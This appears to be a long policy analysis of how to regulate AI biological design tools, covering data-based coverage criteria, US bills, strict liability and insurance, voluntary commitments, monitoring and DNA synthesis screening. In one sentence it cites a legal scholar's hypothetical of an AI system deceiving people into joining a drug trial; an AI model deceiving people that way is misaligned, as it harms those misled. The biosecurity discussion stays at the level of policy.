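This is not necessarily a flaw, because Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a narrow law and did not expect the models of 2024 to pose a substantial risk. But it means that, for some years, almost all the specialised tools covered by the law would be covered because of the data criterion. For example, a team might train a model the size of RoseTTAFold on a laboratory's unpublished measurements of how easily different variants of a virus spread. The training would take less than 1/200,000 of the compute in the 10^26 threshold, and would also fall below the 10^23 threshold. The data criterion would cover the model, provided that the law did not also require more compute than the training used.

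Some scientific evidence supports concentrating on data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite research suggesting that data on pathogens that infect humans significantly improve a model's ability to design more dangerous ones. They add that researchers still need to establish which types of data matter most. Compute measures only the size of a training run, and a large model trained on plant enzymes may be far less worrying than a small one trained on viruses.

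Even so, the data criterion would be harder to put into law. The *Science* article calls for "at least a lower quantity" of compute without giving a figure, while Pillay describes the criterion as covering models of any size, so a legislature would have to choose. The words "not widely accessible" would also let someone avoid the law altogether by training or fine-tuning a model on pathogen data that are already public. And officials would often have to rely on developers to tell them what data a model was trained on, since fewer than half of the models in Epoch AI's database have public training data. Compute is easier to verify because a large computing bill is difficult to hide.

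A later proposal might help define "especially sensitive" data. In February 2026 Bloomfield and a group from several universities suggested sorting new biological datasets into five tiers, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe. Most data would stay open. At the strictest tier, researchers could analyse the data only inside a secure system, and the government would review their outputs and control any resulting models. A statute could require an evaluation whenever a developer trained or fine-tuned a model on data from the upper tiers. Developers would then know before they started whether the law applied.

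Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would give regulators much wider powers. Their rules could cover any model below the general compute threshold on the basis of certain biological capabilities or "having been trained on biological data". Read literally, the second condition includes every specialised design tool, from Evo 2 to a student's model of enzyme stability. The regulator could write exemptions, but developers would have to rely on it to do so. Using capability alone would also be difficult, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. The regulator could use a short declaration of a model's purpose and training data to decide which tools need the full evaluation.

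### Bills and public calls for testing

Calls for compulsory testing grew louder in 2026, but most of them concerned general-purpose models. In June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI models should undergo mandatory third-party testing for risks that include helping someone make biological weapons, according to The Straits Times. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits of "advanced AI models", citing whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving AI agents. Congress could grant these requests without requiring developers to test protein models.

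Several bills are also limited to frontier models. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn, would have the Department of Energy evaluate frontier models before deployment. Its list of risks includes help with biological weapons, but a design tool is unlikely to count as a frontier model. A 2024 bill from Senator Romney and others would have let a new Commerce Department office block a frontier model's release, but it expired with that Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on AI legislation.

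The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, sets duties according to the size of the developer. These duties include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The strictest tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece that criticises the bill. Google is large enough to qualify, but the University of Washington and the Arc Institute are not. Regulating by size works badly for biological design tools, because a small academic group can build an important one, though it may be reasonable for frontier chatbots, which only rich companies can afford to build.

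CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits without endorsing the whole bill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* reports that the company has also endorsed three bills on biological data and standards. One would create a secure portal for biological datasets, another would standardise data for use in AI, and the third would fund measurement standards for engineering biology. All three deal with biology, but none would require developers to test a model. Nor would the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would make DNA synthesis screening compulsory.

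Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced a stronger testing bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of "covered foundation models" would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and again after substantial changes. The agency would check for capabilities that could assist with biological weapons, among other threats. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The time limit settles the question of timing that the *Science* article left open, and it protects developers from indefinite delay. Whether the bill would cover Evo 2 depends on how the Commerce Department defined the covered models.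 A definition like California's, which requires broad training data and general output, would exclude it.

Senator Cantwell's October 2026 framework could more easily cover biological tools. She wants federal standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, including through biological threats, with independent audits before covered models are released, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A test based on potential harm could include a small but dangerous design tool. But she presented the framework as a plan for frontier AI, and it is not yet a bill.

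The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), where several of the *Science* authors have worked, has asked Congress for a more specific measure, a narrow law on the gravest risks of AI in biology that could include evaluation standards. None of the bills that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list from the current and previous Congresses would require testing of specialised design tools before release.

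## The case for strict liability and compulsory insurance

A design tool could pass an evaluation and still help someone cause a disaster, and an evaluation law alone would not compensate the victims. Supporters of strict liability want the developer to pay for catastrophic harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, and to carry insurance so that it can pay. Most of them had general-purpose models in mind, so their proposals would need some adapting to fit design tools.

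### What an injured person must prove today

Suppose a small American company publishes the weights of a protein design model, and a criminal uses an altered copy to help make a toxin that injures a commuter. The commuter can sue the company for negligence, since no American statute exempts software from such claims, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. To win, she must show that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

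Duty is probably the easiest of these. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and owes it to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty covers other kinds of loss less fully. A restaurant owner who lost customers during an outbreak but never fell ill would probably recover nothing.

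A disclaimer in the developer's licence would probably not defeat her claim, because the duty does not come from a contract and she never agreed to limit it. The disclaimer could still protect the developer against people who agreed to the licence. For example, if a victim sued a drug firm that had used the model, the disclaimer might stop the firm from recovering its losses from the developer.

Breach is harder to prove. Courts look to safety statutes and industry practice for guidance, but almost no safety statutes cover design tools. Industry practice would help the company, because so few developers document any safeguard, but a court can still find breach when a company follows it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, although carrying them was not yet general practice.

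The commuter would also have to name a precaution that would have prevented her injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that American courts do not count refraining from building or deploying a system as such a precaution. She would do better to argue that the company should have offered the model through a monitored service. The company could answer that biologists publish their models so that others can check them.

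To prove causation, a claimant must show that the attack would have failed, or done less harm, without the tool. But the attacker might have succeeded with a different model or with none, and investigators may never learn which software he used. Moulange and colleagues suggest that developers could put a recognisable signature in AI-generated designs to help trace them to their source.

The criminal's decision to misuse a tool also makes it harder to hold the developer liable. Courts once tended to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between a careless defendant and the injury. The modern trend, van der Merwe and colleagues write, is to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Years of public warnings make the misuse of design tools foreseeable in a general sense, and developers who signed the voluntary commitments on protein design have acknowledged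 the risk in writing. But judges have wide discretion in applying this test. Some have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. States differ on when gun makers must pay for mass shootings, and they could differ similarly on design tools.

Courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which are Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how serious the danger is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. They rarely add new activities, and they usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. A developer permanently loses control of a model's weights by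 publishing them, which makes it more like a dynamite manufacturer than a firm that blasts with dynamite. A legislature would therefore probably have to act before courts held the developer strictly liable.

### Why supporters would remove the fault requirement

The economic argument for strict liability is that a developer gains customers, citations or prestige from releasing a dangerous tool, while most of the possible victims are strangers. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, contrasts AI with climate change. Governments can tax carbon because each tonne does roughly the same damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil expects the risk of a given AI release to be hard to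 price in advance, but expects that courts can often trace the harm afterwards.

That is a reasonable expectation for a chatbot that gives a user bad instructions, but less reasonable for a protein model whose output passes through several laboratories. Even under strict liability, the commuter would have to prove causation.

Supporters also argue that developers know most about their own products. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that liability leaves developers to work out which steps would make a system safe, so the government does not need to know them. This is useful in a field without a standard test. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a company, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier AI companies' practices as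 often highly opaque.

Secrecy is a smaller problem with design tools, since many developers publish their code and some publish their training data. A victim's expert could examine both. Academic developers may also know less about misuse than the argument assumes, since few of them are experts in biosecurity.

The strongest argument for applying strict liability to biological design tools may be that negligence law requires so little of developers when a field has few established precautions. A developer could run the few tests its peers run, publish the weights and owe nothing for the remaining risk. Under strict liability it would still bear that risk, which would give it a reason to look for better precautions or to choose managed access instead of publication. Weil thinks strict liability would also be easier for courts to apply, because they would not have to decide how much care a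 highly technical field requires.

### When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Many developers of design tools would be in this position after a catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a tool creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is $1 trillion divided by 100,000, or $10 million. If the developer has $10 million in assets, it can lose no more than that, however large the catastrophe, so its expected payment is $10 million divided by 100,000, or $100.

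Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy $1 billion of cover. The pure premium, which covers expected claims but not the insurer's costs or profit, is $1 billion divided by 100,000, or $10,000. The last column of the table shows how much each party would save if a safety measure halved the risk.

| Who bears the cost | Most they could lose | Expected cost | Saving if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
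| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $10 million | $5 million |
| Insurer providing $1 billion of cover | $1 billion | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Uninsured developer with $10 million | $10 million | $100 | $50 |

An uninsured developer that thought only about money would not spend $60 on a test worth $5 million to society. With insurance, it might spend up to $5,000, provided the insurer lowered the premium to match. That is a hundred times the most it would spend without insurance, but the premium still reflects only a thousandth of the expected cost. Larger cover would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it.

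A $10,000 premium is also about what it would have cost to train RoseTTAFold. A well-funded institute could afford this for one high-risk model, but a small laboratory might not. The premium depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can yet estimate with any confidence. If that chance were 1 in a million, the premium should be $1,000.

Weil would also address losses too large to collect by letting courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If deploying that system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive an extra $20 million.

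For this to work, American law would have to change. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the actual harm. The ratio here would be 200 to 1. Weil also accepts that the method fails if near misses are unlikely, because developers could then ignore the threat. Design tools add another problem, since a university spin-off that could not pay $1 trillion could not pay $2 billion either. Insurance might not help, because some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages.

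Weil's other proposal suits small developers better. Legislatures would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation, although a private insurer would in effect decide whether a release went ahead.

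### An earlier plan for pathogen research

The idea of pricing biological risk predates the debate over AI. In 2012 scientists reported versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. The American government later commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study such research. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words, so funders could not compare the two on a common scale.

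In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed estimating only the risk, converting it into money and adding it to the cost of the grant. Reviewers would then judge whether the science was worth the full cost, just as they already consider the cost of equipment and salaries. Insurers could set the price through compulsory liability cover, or a public body could assess the risk and charge the laboratory directly.

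Farquhar and his co-authors supported the case for strict liability with the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, England. Poorly maintained drainage caused the outbreak, but prosecutors could not seek damages because nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent. The cost fell on the government, on farmers and on consumers, who paid more for food. Under strict liability, proof that the virus came from the site could have been enough to win damages. They also noted that many universities self-insure against accidents and could not pay for a catastrophe.

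Design tools resemble this research in that universities build many of them, grants often pay for the work, and a funder could add a premium to a project's budget. But Farquhar and colleagues thought insurance worked best where the main danger was an accident. If a terrorist used information from a published paper, they wrote, establishing liability would take a long legal dispute, and uncertainty about who was liable might discourage useful research. They considered the direct charge better for deliberate misuse, because nobody would have to prove afterwards which laboratory was responsible.

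The main worry about design tools is deliberate misuse, so this reasoning favours a charge over liability. But developers would lobby whoever set the charge, and that body, unlike an insurer, would lose no money if it got the amount wrong. A charge would also give victims no claim against anyone, so they would depend on the government to set the money aside and pay it out.

### Liability for releasing weights

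Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, based mainly at MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, proposed a more detailed scheme for large language models in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* (2023). The scheme starts from the premise that a stranger who alters a published model and makes it dangerous may be impossible to identify.

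Their rule would apply only to catastrophes. Lawmakers would set a threshold of deaths, economic damage or both, perhaps as a fraction of the toll of Covid-19. Above that threshold, developers would be liable for foreseeable harm their model contributed to, directly or indirectly, no matter who used it. The rule would cover developers who published their weights and those who lost them through an accident, a dishonest employee or an outside thief. Lawmakers could cap the liability, as American law does for nuclear accidents.

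Gopal and colleagues would make insurance compulsory, with severe criminal penalties for going without it. Premiums would depend on the model's evaluated biological capability. A thorough evaluation would reduce the insurer's uncertainty and so lower the developer's premium, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Developers would look for evaluators whom insurers trusted, so the government would not have to design the tests, whereas under the *Science* proposal officials would write them.

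The scheme proposed by Gopal and colleagues is not completely strict, because it would require evidence that the risk was known. A developer would not pay for a danger that nobody had recognised. This condition makes the rule fairer, but it could also give developers a reason not to look for risks. Compulsory insurance would partly offset that incentive if insurers charged more for untested models.

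The rule would also give developers a strong reason to keep their weights private. A company that ran its model as a service and kept the weights secure would face no liability under the scheme, even if a customer misused the service, while a laboratory that published an equally capable model would need insurance.

Moulange and colleagues applied the idea to biological design tools in the same year. They listed it as one way to expand developers' liability, among 25 measures they thought worth exploring. They considered seven of the measures particularly promising, based on feasibility and likely effect. Those seven included evaluations, managed access and DNA synthesis screening, but not this idea. The only specific reason they gave for leaving it out was the disclaimers in open-source licences.

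The number of modified versions is likely to make these models hard to insure. Under a rule that covers indirect contributions, the original developer of a general protein model could owe damages for harm caused by a copy that someone else fine-tuned on virus data years later. The person who fine-tuned the copy and published it would also be liable, but might be unable to pay. An insurer would have to price every future use of the original weights on the day of release. For a family like ESM-2, on which other teams have already based dozens of models, the insurer would have to guess a great deal.

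The criminal penalty creates another difficulty. A doctoral student who posts a model of enzyme stability should need no insurance, since the model could not lead to a catastrophe, but somebody would have to confirm this before she could safely publish. A rule meant for a handful of dangerous tools would therefore add a step to hundreds of harmless releases, unless it came with a list of exempt types of model.

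### The 2026 model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for American states to adopt. It would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm would mean at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers could not avoid liability by contract or by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

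The bill treats published weights much as Gopal and colleagues do. A developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving its model, or any model derived from it, for five years after release. An insurer could price a five-year risk more easily than an unlimited one. But copies of the weights would still be circulating in the sixth year, when laboratory work might be cheaper and the same model more useful to a criminal.

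According to the institute's summary, the bill excludes narrow, single-task tools. The bill's text is less clear-cut but has nearly the same effect. To count as a frontier developer, an organization must have carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, a threshold that each state could change. It must also control a model that can work in at least two "domains of human cognitive activity", such as language or planning, and that could cause a catastrophe. The Arc Institute's largest Evo 2 run was far below the compute threshold, and the bill explicitly exempts accredited universities.

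Google is a harder case, because the bill applies the compute threshold to the developer rather than each model, and Google has probably passed it with its language models. AlphaFold would then fall outside the bill only because predicting the shapes of molecules is not obviously work in two domains of human thought. The sentence excluding single-task models does not settle the question, because it refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. A life sciences model built from a large language model, such as GPT-Rosalind, would probably count as a frontier model.

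If a frontier company's agent used a university's protein model in an attack, only the company would be strictly liable, although victims could still sue the university for negligence. This makes some sense, because the company is more likely to be able to pay. But if a skilled group used the protein model without a frontier model, nobody would be strictly liable. Sandbrink's original concern was that design tools would help such groups.

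The bill also does not require insurance. That matters less for the richest AI companies than for a start-up with $10 million, though even a company worth $100 billion could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. To extend the bill to design tools, a legislature would need to lower the compute threshold, rewrite the definition of a frontier model, reconsider the exemption for universities and add compulsory insurance.

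### Accreditation as an alternative

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has proposed a more lenient way to clarify liability, which does apply to design tools. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) wrote to the White House science office in October 2025 about systems trained "in whole or in part on biological data". One of their concerns was protecting developers. They cited a RAND report which found that AI developers may already be liable for negligence, defective products or public nuisance, especially if they ignore industry best practice. Large AI companies can afford the evaluations that best practice involves, but start-ups and academics may not be able to.

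Hopkins and colleagues want CAISI to publish biosecurity standards after public consultation. Another federal programme would accredit private evaluators, who would certify developers that met the standards. Congress would also override a narrow set of state AI laws on national security matters such as biosecurity. Hopkins and colleagues expect courts to treat a certificate as strong evidence of good practice, which would protect developers from most claims.

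They prefer this to SB 813, a California bill under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. They think the bill is too broad and fear that developers would shop around for the most lenient certifier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) goes further than either, proposing that frontier developers that voluntarily join a private certification scheme be protected from liability when customers misuse their models.

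Hopkins and colleagues may be too confident about the effect of a certificate. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, and a voluntary standard would hardly count for more. A reliable safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers who meet a set standard, would need a statute.

The proposal would still make breach easier to prove. If a company had ignored a federal standard, the injured commuter could use that standard to show what the company should have done. But if the company had a certificate, she would probably lose. Under strict liability she could win in either case. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting a certificate lower a developer's insurance premium while leaving its liability in place.

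### Objections to strict liability

Developers of useful tools create benefits they aren't paid for, so opponents of strict liability say it is unfair and wasteful to charge them for all the harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, defends negligence partly for this reason in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under negligence, a court can consider the benefits to other people when deciding what care was reasonable, whereas strict liability ignores them. The objection is especially strong for free scientific software. A laboratory that gives away a protein model may help thousands of researchers and earn nothing, yet it would pay the whole insurance premium.

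Weil replies that governments should reward useful work directly, through grants, prizes and tax credits, instead of letting developers impose risks on the public. Farquhar and colleagues similarly suggest increasing research budgets to cover the new cost. They point out that taxpayers already carry the risk, since governments pay after a disaster. The reply is sound if governments provide the money, but requiring insurance without funding it would make useful tools more expensive to release.

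Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because a worrying test result can become evidence against them. Strict liability removes one reason to stay silent, since a victim no longer has to prove carelessness, but a developer would still rather not document that its tool could have contributed to an attack. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar danger in penalising laboratories that report accidents, and suggested forbidding insurers from raising premiums after a report. For design tools, the simplest answer is to make evaluation compulsory, so that a developer cannot protect itself by remaining ignorant. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check how developers investigate risks.

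Supporters of strict liability care mainly about compensation and prevention. A criminal who misuses a tool should go to prison but is unlikely to have a billion dollars to compensate victims, so supporters would make the developer pay, although some people object that the criminal should. Their position is harder to defend when the tool made only a small difference. If an attacker used an agent, three protein models and a textbook, a rule covering every "indirect" contribution could make one developer pay for the whole disaster even if its tool contributed little. The model bill limits this risk by excluding remote contributors and letting a developer that has paid recover shares from the others. A law for design tools would need similar limits, and perhaps a requirement that the tool made a substantial difference.

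National law also has limited reach. An American court can order a foreign laboratory to pay, but courts in the laboratory's country may refuse to enforce the order. Weil says that a treaty on enforcing such judgments would help but may not be feasible. Farquhar and colleagues suggested that leading journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. Journals could extend this requirement to papers on high-risk design tools, which would give academic developers everywhere a reason to buy insurance. The requirement would not affect a company that never intended to publish.

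Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, since a court cannot make a company pay more than it has and lawsuits can take years. Weil would put liability first and use regulation to fill the gaps. His case depends on developers having enough money or insurance to take the threat of liability seriously. The universities and small companies that build most design tools will rarely have either until insurers are willing to cover these tools on a large scale.

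## The case for lighter rules

Many people who worry about biological design tools still think it is too early to impose legal requirements on developers. Most of the tools pose little danger and help researchers a great deal, and experts have not agreed on how to identify the dangerous few. A law written now could burden hundreds of harmless projects and still miss the dangerous ones.

These critics still want governments and scientists to act. They favor voluntary commitments by developers, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and monitoring of the tools, with legislation only if the evidence becomes more worrying. DNA screening may itself require a law, but that law would apply to companies that make DNA or the machines that produce it, not to developers of AI models.

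### What protein designers promised

In October 2023 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held a summit on AI safety, which led to the voluntary commitments that Bloomfield and colleagues thought would fail. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed on when the university announced the commitments, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. By April 2025 the *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (2024) had 186 signatories, including David Baker, who leads the institute and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design; the Harvard geneticist George Church; and researchers at Google DeepMind and EvolutionaryScale.

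Signatories make ten commitments. They promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and to help improve the screening. They will also continuously evaluate their own software, try to reduce any meaningful risks, meet regularly to review dangers in the field, and report worrying research practices. They would keep tools open by default and limit access only if they had identified a meaningful risk that they could not resolve. They warn against exaggerating risks as an excuse to restrict open science.

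The promise to evaluate is loose. Testing before release is only one of the suggested ways to carry it out, and signatories may choose whatever approach is "appropriate for them". They signed as individuals, so a scientist's signature does not bind her university or company. The text covers protein design, so it leaves out genome models such as the Arc Institute's Evo 2, although the institute's Patrick Hsu signed it.

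Voluntary norms do have an advantage over an American statute, because they can spread across borders. Scientists at Peking University and ShanghaiTech University have signed the original commitments. The community has also built on them. A workshop in January 2025 led to recommended actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders, set out in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025).

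The commitments are weakly enforced. Nobody audits the signatories, and a researcher who breaks a promise risks only her reputation. Epoch AI's survey covers models released from September 2024, six months after the commitments appeared, and few of the developers reported any risk-related evaluation. Most of them had probably never signed, so the survey does not show that signatories broke their word, but it does suggest that the commitments had not made such evaluation normal practice.

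Halstead, who favours monitoring over immediate regulation of developers, also doubts that self-regulation will work for biological design tools, because it is easier to sustain among a few similar companies than among many research groups in different countries. He concludes that if governments decide these tools need safeguards, they will have to rely especially heavily on legal requirements.

### Safeguards that developers can adopt

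A developer who wants to reduce the risk has several options. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter and Wheeler's report for NTI, recommends pilot projects for both built-in safeguards and managed access. The report draws on interviews with more than 20 experts.

One built-in safeguard is to leave data on viruses and toxins out of the tool's training set. The tool can also check what a user enters and what it produces, then refuse a risky request or pass it to a person for review. A third idea is to attach to each design a record of how it was made, with a cryptographic signature that would reveal tampering. A DNA supplier could then see how a customer arrived at an unfamiliar sequence, which might help it judge whether the purpose was legitimate.

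Safeguards of this kind are least reliable in open-weight models because, as Halstead points out, people who download a model can generally remove them. Managed access avoids this problem by keeping the weights with the developer. The developer might let anyone use a protein model for industrial enzymes but ask for proof of identity and a stated purpose before enabling functions that deal with human viruses. A vaccine laboratory would then have to fill in a form, but a student working on detergents would not.

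Few academic groups have the staff to vet users themselves. Carter and Wheeler therefore suggest a shared platform with computing resources and collaboration tools, which would give researchers a reason to use it instead of downloading a model. They also want developers to find out why users prefer one form of access to another, and they propose a written framework for managing access to both models and new biological data.

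For now these are mostly proposals, and Carter and Wheeler write that few safeguards exist. Managed access also works poorly if only some developers adopt it. If one developer turns someone away, that person can download a comparable open model from another, so the careful developer loses users without making anyone much safer. A legal duty would at least apply equally to developers in the same country.

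### Monitoring first and legislating later

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has made the most direct argument for waiting. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, Smith, Rose and colleagues advised Britain not to regulate yet, because neither the risks nor the possible remedies were understood well enough to decide what a law should cover. They also thought evaluating these tools was impractical at the time.

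They recommended that the government regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts about what the tools can do. The results would show which standards should apply to which models and where research on safeguards was most needed. Meanwhile, the government's technology department would write voluntary guidelines for developers, and officials would look for other ways to encourage compliance. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since disbanded that department, The Straits Times reports. The AI Security Institute could still carry out the reviews, but another part of government would have to write the guidelines.

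In the review Halstead describes, officials would first list the capabilities that could make a tool dangerous and estimate how much risk each would create. They would then search published work for signs that existing tools had those capabilities. This costs far less than laboratory testing and produces no new dangerous knowledge. Halstead would still keep the results confidential, because gathering worrying findings in one place could draw attention to them.

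He says the government could respond to a worrying result by commissioning a more thorough assessment, paying for research on safeguards, issuing voluntary guidance or introducing new regulation. He thinks developers might eventually need government approval before publishing especially high-risk tools, which is close to what Bloomfield and colleagues want.

Neither Halstead nor Smith and colleagues specify which findings should lead to which response. If a review found laboratory results confirming that a tool could correctly predict a trait on the government's list, officials could reasonably respond with a new law or with another study. Unless they had chosen the response in advance, a government under pressure from industry could keep asking for more evidence. The *Science* proposal would have officials set thresholds before testing a model, and a monitoring programme could do the same.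 For example, it might commit the government to a full assessment after one confirmed result, and to drafting legislation after similar results from two or three independent groups.

Monitoring has already produced worrying results. The Global Risk Index, which considers each tool's capabilities for misuse, maturity and availability, rated 13 leading tools as high concern. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed in its final stage. There are good security reasons for withholding the names, but doing so makes it harder for legislators to debate whether the findings justify a law. Neither Britain nor the United States has responded to the index with binding rules for developers.

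Timing is a harder problem, because a literature review can only find dangers in tools that someone has already described, and by then the weights may be public and impossible to recall. This matters less if capabilities improve gradually, since reviewers will probably see a mildly worrying tool before a very dangerous one, giving legislators some warning. If capabilities jumped suddenly, legislators could do nothing about the tool that caused the alarm.

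### Screening the DNA

Anyone who wants to use a digital design has to make it first. The signatories of the 2024 commitments, including Baker and Church, wrote that a computer-designed protein cannot cause harm "unless it is physically produced". They therefore saw the manufacture of synthetic DNA as a key point for stopping misuse.

Baker and Church had made a more specific proposal in *Science* two months earlier. They wanted repositories to hold suppliers' records of every synthetic gene, and investigators to consult them only in an emergency, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). These records could help investigators trace an attack, which might deter some attackers, though they could not stop an order. They could also help an injured person prove causation in court, if the law allowed it.

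In a post quoted by DailyAI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued for regulating synthesis machines and their firmware, "not the AI research itself". This would leave scientists free to publish their models. It would also address dangers unrelated to AI, which Halstead considers important because thousands of people can already make viruses without AI tools.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how a company that sells synthetic DNA compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. It would normally fill an order for a harmless glowing protein without further checks. If a vaccine laboratory ordered part of a dangerous virus, the supplier would find a match and ask about the laboratory's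 work.

Many large suppliers follow a common screening protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that screens. Voluntary screening therefore has the same weakness as voluntary evaluation, and the people who know the industry best are asking for a law.

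Screening also needs better technology. Comparing orders with a list works well when a threat resembles something already on it. CSIS expects list-based systems to miss AI-generated agents over time and recommends screening that assesses what a sequence does, with closer checks for riskier functions. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-designed sequences could escape some screening software. Before publishing, they worked with screening providers on a fix, and the updated software performed much better, though not perfectly. Wittmann and Horvitz, both at Microsoft, had signed the 2024 commitments, so the fix is also evidence that voluntary cooperation can improve screening.

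Screening by function is hard to turn into a legal standard. An American standard for mail-order DNA was due to move from screening by resemblance to screening by function on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that, less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

### American and British plans for screening

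On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy, 15 months after the deadline set by executive order. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen all but the shortest orders with a system checked by the standards agency NIST. NIST will also test suppliers instead of relying on the suppliers' assurances.

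The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is close to the control over firmware that LeCun suggested, and it partly answers the objection from Bloomfield and colleagues that skilled people might obtain dangerous material without placing a screened order.

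But the policy depends on federal money. A privately funded company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. A future president could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

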